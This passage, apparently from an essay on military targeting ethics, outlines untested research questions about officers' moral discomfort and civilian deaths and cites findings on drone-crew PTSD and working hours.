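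Nobody appears to have tested whether decision-makers who feel more discomfort wrongly kill fewer people. Researchers could start with simulations in which they know who is a civilian. They would need to measure how uneasy officers felt before each decision, how many civilians the officers killed, and how many people died because the officers held back. They would also need to give every officer the same cases, since harder cases probably produce both more discomfort and more mistakes. It is also unknown whether officers who use targeting software suffer more or less moral injury than those who don't.

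Militaries can reduce some of the suffering before these questions are answered. Chappelle and colleagues found a higher risk of PTSD symptoms among crew members who worked 51 hours or more a week, and the US Air Force already places chaplains and mental health staff in drone units. Shorter hours and better care might spare operators some of the harm without taking the decision away from them.
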